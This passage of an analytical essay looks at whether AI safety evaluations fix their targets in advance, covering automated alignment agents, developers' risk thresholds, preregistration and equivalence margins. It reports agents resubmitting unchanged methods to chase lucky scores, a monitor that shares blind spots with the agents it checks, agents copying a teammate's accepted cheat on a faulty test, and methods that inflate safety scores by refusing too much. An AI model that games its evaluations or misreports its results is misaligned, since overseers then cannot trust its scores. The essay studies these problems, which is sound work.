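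The gap is much smaller when the best human idea is compared with the agents' best method. The paper's results for deception include human ideas at 51% and 68%, against 82% for the agents' best method. An idea that failed the capability check was scored as zero, so these two scores count only if the ideas passed. Chen and colleagues report that agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea on the four failures where a valid idea scored above zero. Their times for the individual failures give that average only if deception is one of the four, so at least one of the six deception ideas must have passed with a score above zero.

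The 68% idea probably passed. Anthropic writes that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which matches 82 divided by 68, and Anthropic had little reason to choose a disqualified idea that made Claude's lead look smaller. The 51% and 68% scores add up to 119%, an average of 19.8% over six ideas, so the other four probably scored about zero. If the 68% idea failed, the agents' lead over the best valid idea would be about 31 points instead of 14.

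Some of the 14-point lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of roughly 150 methods biases the agents' figure upwards, but don't estimate by how much. If the original model scored 50% on each of three deception benchmarks with 200 examples, and all 150 methods were equally good, the best would appear to close about 6 points more of the headroom than it really did. The true bias should be smaller because the methods differed in quality. The human scores were less exposed to luck because the researchers trained a model three times for each idea.

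The agents' main advantage was that they could run an idea, see its score and revise it. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, but they couldn't test it. In the April study by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the human researchers spent seven days tuning methods. The best human idea on deception and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. The human author described the training settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them.

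Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which supports this explanation, since the starting idea seems to have mattered less than the many rounds of revision that followed. The researchers say they don't consider the contest with humans a direct comparison. Anthropic repeats this caveat in its announcement, though its chart shows 85% next to 20%.

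But the agents were cheap. On deception, five agents overtook the best human idea in 9.7 hours. At about $4 per agent per hour, they cost roughly $190, not counting the graphics processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A company that wants to test many reasonable methods quickly could find the agents useful even if a human team with the same equipment would have done as well.

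### The comparison with Anthropic's own training

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved partway through training, before most of its safety training. Anthropic describes Sonnet as the weaker model, though the two are only two points apart (156 and 158) on the capability index the researchers used. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

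The winning set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls it "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure, but neither the announcement nor the paper defines "efficient" or gives the size of the production data, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the ratio. If "efficient" refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million. It could also refer to the amount of text or computing time.

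Chen and colleagues make a smaller claim that readers can check. They compare the 2,400 examples with the data used in two published training procedures for open models. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, about 125 times as many, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, about 580 times as many. They describe the difference as "two to three orders of magnitude".

Even these ratios compare different tasks. The Opus checkpoint had already received some training on safety-related data, which the count of 2,400 examples excludes, and full production training has to address far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn in their introduction that the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

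The comparison of 65% with 72% also lacks a baseline, because neither document gives the checkpoint's audit score before Sonnet's training. If the percentages were simple shares of the gap and the checkpoint started at 6 on the ten-point scale, Sonnet's version would score 2.75 and the released model 2.4. If it started at 2, they would score 1.35 and 1.28, and all three models would be close to the safest score. The researchers do give such scores for two large open models. The average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the model with 32 billion parameters and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the one with 72 billion.

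The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that Sonnet was trying to improve. The released model's 72% did not come from such a search. An audit that Sonnet had not worked on would make the comparison fairer and might widen the gap.

### The check for side effects

A method failed the capability check only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a model's score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to fail on that test.

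Scores on that test fell in all ten runs. For prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points, just inside the limit. If the training had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The runs shared prompts and some of the models, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still points to a real loss.

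The rule is also more lenient than an ordinary statistical test, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant at the usual level. With samples of this size, a direct test of the difference would find a drop of roughly 8 to 9 points or more significant, so it would probably have flagged all five of these runs. Mathematics scores also dropped by 10 points in the reward-hacking run, which had the highest headline figure, and by 5 points in the run on social bias. General knowledge scores held up better and were level or higher in eight of the ten runs.

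Anthropic writes in its announcement that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues write "largely preserving general capability" in the web version of their abstract, which is closer to the evidence. They explain in an appendix that their capability check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". They kept the tests small because they had to rerun them for every method, but they could have given the ten winning methods a larger test with little extra work.

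Another possible side effect is refusing harmless requests, which can inflate a safety score. In one jailbreak experiment in the study, agents worked on one benchmark at a time, and the researchers rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80% of the headroom on one benchmark and 95% on another, compared with 29% and 43% for the accepted methods.

The same thing happened when 12 agents spent a week improving the 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures together. The best accepted version scored 22% and the best rejected one 48%, and 69 of the 73 rejections involved too many refusals. The best accepted version had a refusal rating of 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly worse than the limit of 1.024, and passed only because its interval just reached down to the limit. An increase that small hardly matters to a user, but it shows how a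 long search tends to end close to whatever limit the researchers set.

### Safeguards and outside scrutiny

Neither the paper nor the announcement sets a target for headroom closed, so there was no target to move after the results. The researchers also required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before training a model. The system froze the text before anyone saw a score, so the agent could not later revise it to give a better reason for a lucky result. These papers contained no predicted scores, however, and the requirement did not limit how many methods an agent could try. Chen and colleagues plot the score of every method, so readers can see how many attempts it took to find each winner.

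The researchers kept the hidden test data under a separate user account that the agents could not read. They also searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The monitor that confirmed the cases ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model doesn't classify as cheating.

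Shared blind spots are one of the main concerns in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which appeared in May, before the study. It argues that AI systems with common training may make the same mistakes, and that optimisation will concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Chen and colleagues reply that benchmarks, not fallible human judgement, decide whether their methods work. That is a fair answer for benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, but a weaker one for the audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the conversations.

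As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the study. The closest work is *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, in which Arcadia Impact's alignment team analyses logs from its own automated research to examine how failures depend on the task, the metric and the human researchers' input. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so another team could rerun the winning methods with a different auditor and judge.

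## Do AI developers fix their risk thresholds in advance?

Chen and colleagues set no target, but the leading AI developers do publish risk thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They state in their model reports whether a new model has reached a threshold, and they benefit from a low score because a model below the threshold needs fewer safeguards.

### From a test score to a statement about risk

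Developers mostly describe their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer chooses safer substitutes to test the model on, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. The developer compares the scores with a reference point, often those of human experts, and then judges whether the results as a whole put the model over the threshold.

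The developer should write down the deciding scores after choosing the tests and before running them. Suppose human experts score 40% on a laboratory test, and a developer records that it will rule out the dangerous capability only if its model scores below 30%. If the model then scores 45%, the developer has to add safeguards or explain publicly why it is setting aside its own limit. A developer that recorded nothing can dismiss the same score by saying that answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, though that was equally true before the test. The developer also needs a rule for combining tests, because a model will often exceed the limit on some and not on others.

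A small change in the threshold can reverse the conclusion. In an example from *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), models counted as highly capable if they correctly answered more than 60% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. With a threshold of 50%, Claude would also have counted as highly capable. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that their threshold was arbitrary. A company that set the threshold after seeing Claude's score could have chosen whether Claude counted as highly capable.

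### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a reporting checklist called STREAM to compare three model reports from spring 2025. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed in the industry. None of the three developers stated concretely in its report what results would have overturned its conclusion.

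Anthropic came closest to setting public thresholds in advance. It published limits for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine results above and below those limits into a verdict. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally but did not publish them. It may have fixed them in advance, but outsiders could not check.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One comparison is uneven because the virologists took a harder version of the test than the model did. Even so, a reader who learns that a model performs about as well as experts will want to know why its developer considers it safe, and a chart showing only Gemini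 models is unlikely to raise that question.

The answer format can greatly affect a test's results, as OpenAI's report on o3 shows. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research group SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published the recommendation only after the o3 report, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose the format to hide an improvement. But anyone relying on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

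### Do the results support the claims?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has run websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' results mostly did not support their claims of safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them over its High threshold. OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below the threshold.

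Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its biological threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards. It concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not reached the threshold, but mostly did not say which tests supported that conclusion. Anthropic's report on an earlier model had also said that one set of biology tests had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. Anthropic used that set again for the Claude 4 models and reported that they were below the limit, without mentioning its earlier warning.

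Developers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts at each task. In a test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind first allowed a model one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. The first score would have been below a limit of 0.5 and the second above it, so a developer that fixes a limit in advance has to fix the number of attempts as well.

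Even a numerical limit can be useless. For a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set its limit at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so the limit would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach it. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers cannot tell whether the limit was reachable.

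Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, shared many of these complaints but did not conclude that the models were dangerous. In their view, a low score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out the physical skill that comes from practice and barely cover access to a suitable laboratory. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in treating Opus 4 as possibly dangerous. A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended Anthropic's high limits on similar grounds, arguing that tests overstate a model's practical usefulness because they require neither long-term memory nor learning on the job. But the reader could not see why this reasoning would clear Sonnet 4 and not Opus 4.

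If high scores are ambiguous, a developer needs to decide before testing how it will respond to one. In spring 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, while OpenAI classified o3 as below its threshold despite scores at or above expert level. Either policy might be defensible, but a company that can choose between them after the test has not really committed to a threshold.

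Anthropic has since conceded part of the criticism. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low. It said the tests were not strong evidence that the risks were high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. The same month, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

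In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so the gap that Reed and colleagues found is now part of the company's official policy. Anthropic instead offers a regular Risk Report explaining how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. Readers can examine that reasoning, but they cannot tell whether it would have been different if the scores had been higher.

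Other developers' thresholds are similarly vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, describes the industry's thresholds as rarely quantitative, so the public has little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. But vague thresholds don't always lead a developer to declare its model safe. Two months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

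### Which tests developers choose to show

Developers also decide which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one company's announcements and 38.5% were featured in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

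This pattern would appear if companies ran many tests and advertised the ones their models did best on, but there are more innocent explanations. A model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases to use. Proving that companies chose their best results would require the results they did not show. Baack and colleagues also found that developers described the same test as measuring different things. Its creators describe LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

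The study covers advertisements for what models can do but excludes model reports, where the dangerous-capability tests appear. The choice of tests varies in those reports too. Ho and Berg counted ten kinds of biological-risk test for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. All three companies in Reed and colleagues' study used a version of the virology test, but the questions or answer format differed, so readers could not safely compare the scores.

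### More dangerous than what?

A developer that has fixed its tests and limits still has to decide what to compare the model with. Many developers consider "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to what would exist without it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two ways of measuring this. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The researchers reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

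Anthropic uses a pre-AI baseline for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that, with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Other developers lean towards a post-AI baseline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and reported that Google DeepMind assesses dangerous capabilities relative to "widely available" models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

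An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 10% of amateur teams can complete a difficult but harmless laboratory project with 2023 technology. Six models then come out one after another, and each helps slightly more teams to succeed:

| Best model available | Teams that succeed | Gain over previous model | Gain over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 technology | 10% | – | – |
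| First new model | 12% | +2 points | +2 points |
| Second | 14% | +2 points | +4 points |
| Third | 16% | +2 points | +6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | +2 points | +8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | +2 points | +10 points |
| Sixth | 22% | +2 points | +12 points |

If every developer promises to add safeguards when its model raises the success rate by more than 5 points, none of the six models will require them under a post-AI baseline, even though the success rate has more than doubled by the sixth. Under a pre-AI baseline, the third model would already exceed the limit.

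The small steps are also hard to measure. In a trial with 100 teams using the fifth model and 100 using the sixth, the 95% interval around the 2-point gain would be about ±11 points, and the chance of finding a statistically significant increase would be only about 5%. A trial of the same size comparing the sixth model with 2023 technology would have about a 65% chance. Developers could therefore run proper trials and honestly report "no significant increase in risk" for each new model.

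A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference the release will make, which is a good argument for the post-AI baseline. If an equally helpful model is already freely available, holding back the new one prevents little harm. But the gain over this baseline depends on what other companies do. If the maker of the fifth model later adds safeguards that work, the sixth model's contribution doubles from 2 points to 4, even though the sixth model is unchanged. Publishing the gains over both baselines would let readers see the effect of one release and the total so far.

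### How the thresholds have changed

Developers can also revise the thresholds themselves. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated public log of its changes, so its history is the easiest to follow. The table lists the main changes three companies have made to their thresholds or to the consequences of reaching them.

| Date | Policy | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Added a threshold for weapons help to state programmes and split the AI-research threshold in two | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
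| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Reduced four risk levels to two | Same month as o3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thefts that its security must prevent | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Made several thresholds less specific | Three months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro report |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped its commitment to pause on its own | Two weeks after a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
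| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Reworded the AI-research threshold | Five days before its study of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Reworded the threshold for new kinds of weapon | Within about five weeks of Claude Fable 5 |

The OpenAI entry relies on the date and description in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

Chance could explain some of the suspicious-looking timing, because the nearest model release is picked out after the fact. If a company releases a model every two months, a policy change on a random date has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026, so one or two such coincidences would not be surprising. Release dates are also a crude guide to what a developer knew when it changed its policy, because it sees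 test results well before it releases a model.

The change eight days before Claude Opus 4's release deserves more attention than the others because that was the first model for which Anthropic activated the security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it promised to stop. It now excluded state-compromised insiders whether or not they were highly sophisticated, as well as sophisticated insiders with no state behind them. Anthropic called the revision minor. The threshold stayed the same, but the company had to do less once a model reached it.

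Google DeepMind changed the thresholds themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, the earlier version described AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and compared with "historical rates" instead. Google DeepMind also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one definition, and allowed itself to consider how little risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. It published no clear justification for these changes. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public policy while keeping stricter rules internally. The new version also added coverage of manipulation and of models that a company uses only internally.

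Anthropic kept the factor of two in its AI-research threshold but changed what is doubled. In version 3.0, the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, it was double both the rate of progress Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without significant help from AI. If AI normally becomes nine times more powerful in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The new wording is clearer about what "double" means, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they would have to know what Anthropic expected and when it thinks AI's help became significant.

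The change in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to distinguish a clarification from a higher threshold. The earlier wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording covers only models that can substitute for a world-leading specialist through the whole process of designing and using a weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces Anthropic's explanation, from its report on Claude Opus 4.8, that it had clarified its original intent. Anthropic believed that its arguments that past models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. But that would be true even if Anthropic had raised the threshold, since any model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. Anthropic could test whether the new threshold is higher by judging its next few models against both and seeing whether any cross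 only the old one.

### The developers' reasons and their critics

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required, and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic said it changed the policy partly because these preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. When models approached a threshold, the science of testing was not advanced enough for the company to tell whether they had crossed it, so it added the safeguards anyway. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

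Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it could have defined the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

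The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took the rewrite to mean that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he still preferred an open admission to a silent change just before a release. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's detailed explanation with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

The seven expert reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* were harsher. They graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and none scored above a C+ overall. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The panel also objected that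 companies now make their requirements depend on what competitors do. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, all of them can weaken their safeguards without breaking their own policies.

Much of this criticism is more about what developers do when a model reaches a threshold than about the threshold itself. But a fixed threshold doesn't commit a developer to anything unless reaching it requires a response.

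Anthropic's account of the testing problem is believable, and Ho and Berg reached much the same view of biology tests eight months earlier. But it only explains why the company can't write a precise definition that will last for years. Before each new round of tests, a developer could still record which results would change its mind. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing such a list as a non-binding guide and revising it as new information emerges. They argue this would be useful even to companies that prefer to weigh all the evidence together.

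### A template with numbers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows what written limits could look like. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It lists tests for each danger, with a blank space beside each test for the developer's limit and reference scores to help the developer choose one. On a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. On a second protocol test, human experts score 38.4% and GPT-4o scores 20%.

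The developer sets its limits well below these scores. If a model reaches any one limit, stricter measures take effect immediately, beginning with more thorough tests of whether it is dangerous. Suppose the limits are 45% on the first test and 15% on the second, and a model scores 40% and 18%. The second score triggers the stricter measures, even though the first is below its limit. Adding tests therefore makes the rule more cautious.

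This design also avoids much of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. A low score counts as reassurance, and a high score requires the developer to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The developer can still change the limits, but a committee must approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer must publish the change and keep a log. With only two weeks' notice, a developer could still revise a limit after seeing early results, so METR's procedure would be stronger if changes applied only to models the developer had not yet begun to test.

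Limits like these would no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that two of the three most common public biology tests were already largely saturated, so a leading model would immediately exceed any cautious limit on them. METR acknowledges that frontier companies would need a more detailed version. They would have to set their limits for the slow and expensive tests, such as laboratory trials with human volunteers, before those tests begin.

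## Does registering a target in advance work?

A developer that holds the only copy of its target can rewrite it after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against this by leaving a dated copy of the plan with a third party. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) describes the plan as covering the hypotheses, the predicted results, and all data collection, coding and statistical analysis. Researchers usually deposit it on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which dates it and lets them keep it private until they are ready to publish.

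In the invented example, the company would state in its plan the version of the tool, the source of the 500 prompts, the rule for scoring answers and the 90% target. It would also state whether the score itself or the lower end of its 95% interval has to reach 90%. A score of 92% would pass under the first rule but fail under the second, because the interval starts at about 89.6%.

A registered report adds a review before any data exist. A journal's reviewers read the plan, and if they approve the question and the methods, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Reviewers can then object to a bad test or an easy target while the researchers can still change it, and a disappointing result is less likely to go unpublished. But someone has to find qualified reviewers and the researchers have to wait for them, whereas ordinary preregistration needs only a third party to record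 the plan's date. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tried registered reports in 2020 and 2021.

### Evidence from medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure of success. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, while none of the earlier teams had.

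Registration could explain the fall if the earlier teams had measured many things and then presented the most favourable one as their main outcome. The later trials offer some support for this. In 12 of the 25, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

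The comparison can't prove that registration was the cause, because the registered trials were also the more recent ones, and anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that routine heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, or that the institute's growing role in designing trials had affected the results.

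Kaplan and Irvin's list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those teams must have registered partway through, so their entries show that they named a primary outcome before publication, but not that they did so before the trial began.

Registration also doesn't stop researchers from departing from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the plan its researchers had recorded beforehand. A changed outcome counted as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed it in the paper.

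| Across 67 trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365 (5.4 per trial) |
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 (87%) |

The 87% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes any trial with even one undeclared secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious fault: they left out a planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a review of earlier work in which eight studies tested this and found that the switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

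### Registration in AI research

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras's own study, which tested models with and without scaffolds, is an exception. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules, the statistical model and a margin of 2 percentage points within which two set-ups would count as equally safe.

The 500 questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, so they did not test whether a model panders to the user's opinions. Gringras kept them as a control, to check whether scaffolds disrupt simple recall, and added 500 opinion questions in an addendum to the registration. Registration didn't prevent the error, but it left a public record of it, whereas an unregistered study could have dropped the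 old questions without saying so. The new questions are a fair test if they were chosen before anyone had seen the models' answers to them, so the date of an addendum matters as much as the date of the original plan.

The paper also logs nine possible departures from the plan. In four cases, the final study followed the plan after all. The other five include a simpler statistical model, a sixth AI model added to the planned five, and a configuration error that halved the intended length limit for scaffolded answers.

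A second registration, for a follow-up experiment, worked less well. Gringras had promised new questions, but all 600 questions also appeared in the main study, and the paper doesn't report the registered statistical tests. Gringras discloses this, but a reader who saw only the word "preregistered" would expect new questions and the registered tests.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used registration on a larger scale, for 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

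Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. For each hypothesis, the protocol also gave a prediction interval, the range in which the result should fall. Predicting a range is a stricter commitment than predicting that cheating will increase, because the result can be too high as well as too low.

However, Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own code repository and plans to release them when the article is published. Until then, outsiders can't check them, and the owner of a repository can usually rewrite its history. Depositing the same files with a third party would take little effort and remove that doubt. One of the most striking figures, that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, comes from a pooled analysis that Vaid planned only after the experiments. Vaid discloses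 this and treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory evidence.

Registering a plan in advance is harder for developers of AI tools than for most drug researchers, because developers learn a great deal about a tool while building it. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, therefore split registration into two stages. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the data, the metric, any cut-off and the baselines. After training but before touching the test data, they register the finished model, say whether they have already seen the test data, and list any changes to their earlier answers. Between the two stages, they can build the model however they like.

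Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions while building models to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one approach, and would probably have otherwise tried two and kept the better one. When asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they didn't report doing so. These sessions suggest that filling in the form doesn't teach people why it matters, but six people and a hypothetical question aren't enough to show that the form improves research.

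### How much worse counts as no worse?

A target can also be a margin. A company that wants to replace its filter with a cheaper one only needs the new filter to be not much worse. In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide how much worse would be acceptable and check whether the data rule out a bigger loss. In an equivalence test, they check that the difference is within the margin in both directions.

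Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test will often miss a real difference. A developer hoping to find none could test fewer prompts. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval around the difference. The whole interval must lie within the margin to show equivalence, but only its lower end must to show non-inferiority. A small test is more likely to fail under this rule because its interval is wider.

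Suppose the old filter stops 90% of harmful prompts and the cheaper one stops 89.5%, each measured on its own set of prompts:

| Prompts per filter | 90% interval for the difference | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −3.7 to +2.7 | not shown | not shown | no worse |
| 5,000 | −1.5 to +0.5 | not shown | no worse | no worse |

A developer who had seen these intervals could pick a margin of 4 points for the small test or 2 points for the large one and report that the cheaper filter was "no worse". Developers therefore have to set the margin, like any other target, before they see the results.

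Gringras's results show how much can depend on the choice of margin. The overall safety score was 0.8 points lower with the ReAct scaffold than without a scaffold (90% interval −1.2 to −0.3). That counts as equivalent with the registered margin of 2 points, but not with a margin of 1. The difference was also statistically significant, which is compatible with equivalence because a large study can show that a difference is real but too small to matter.

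Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. But how much a 2-point difference matters depends on the starting score. A rise from 30% unsafe answers to 32% is slight, while a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the rate.

An average can also hide large differences. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer scored 0.8 points lower overall, which was within the margin. But it scored 7.6 points lower on social bias and 4.1 points higher on common misconceptions. Gringras also tested the benchmarks separately, and only four of the 12 comparisons met the margin. A developer that registered a margin for the average alone could honestly report such a scaffold as equivalent.

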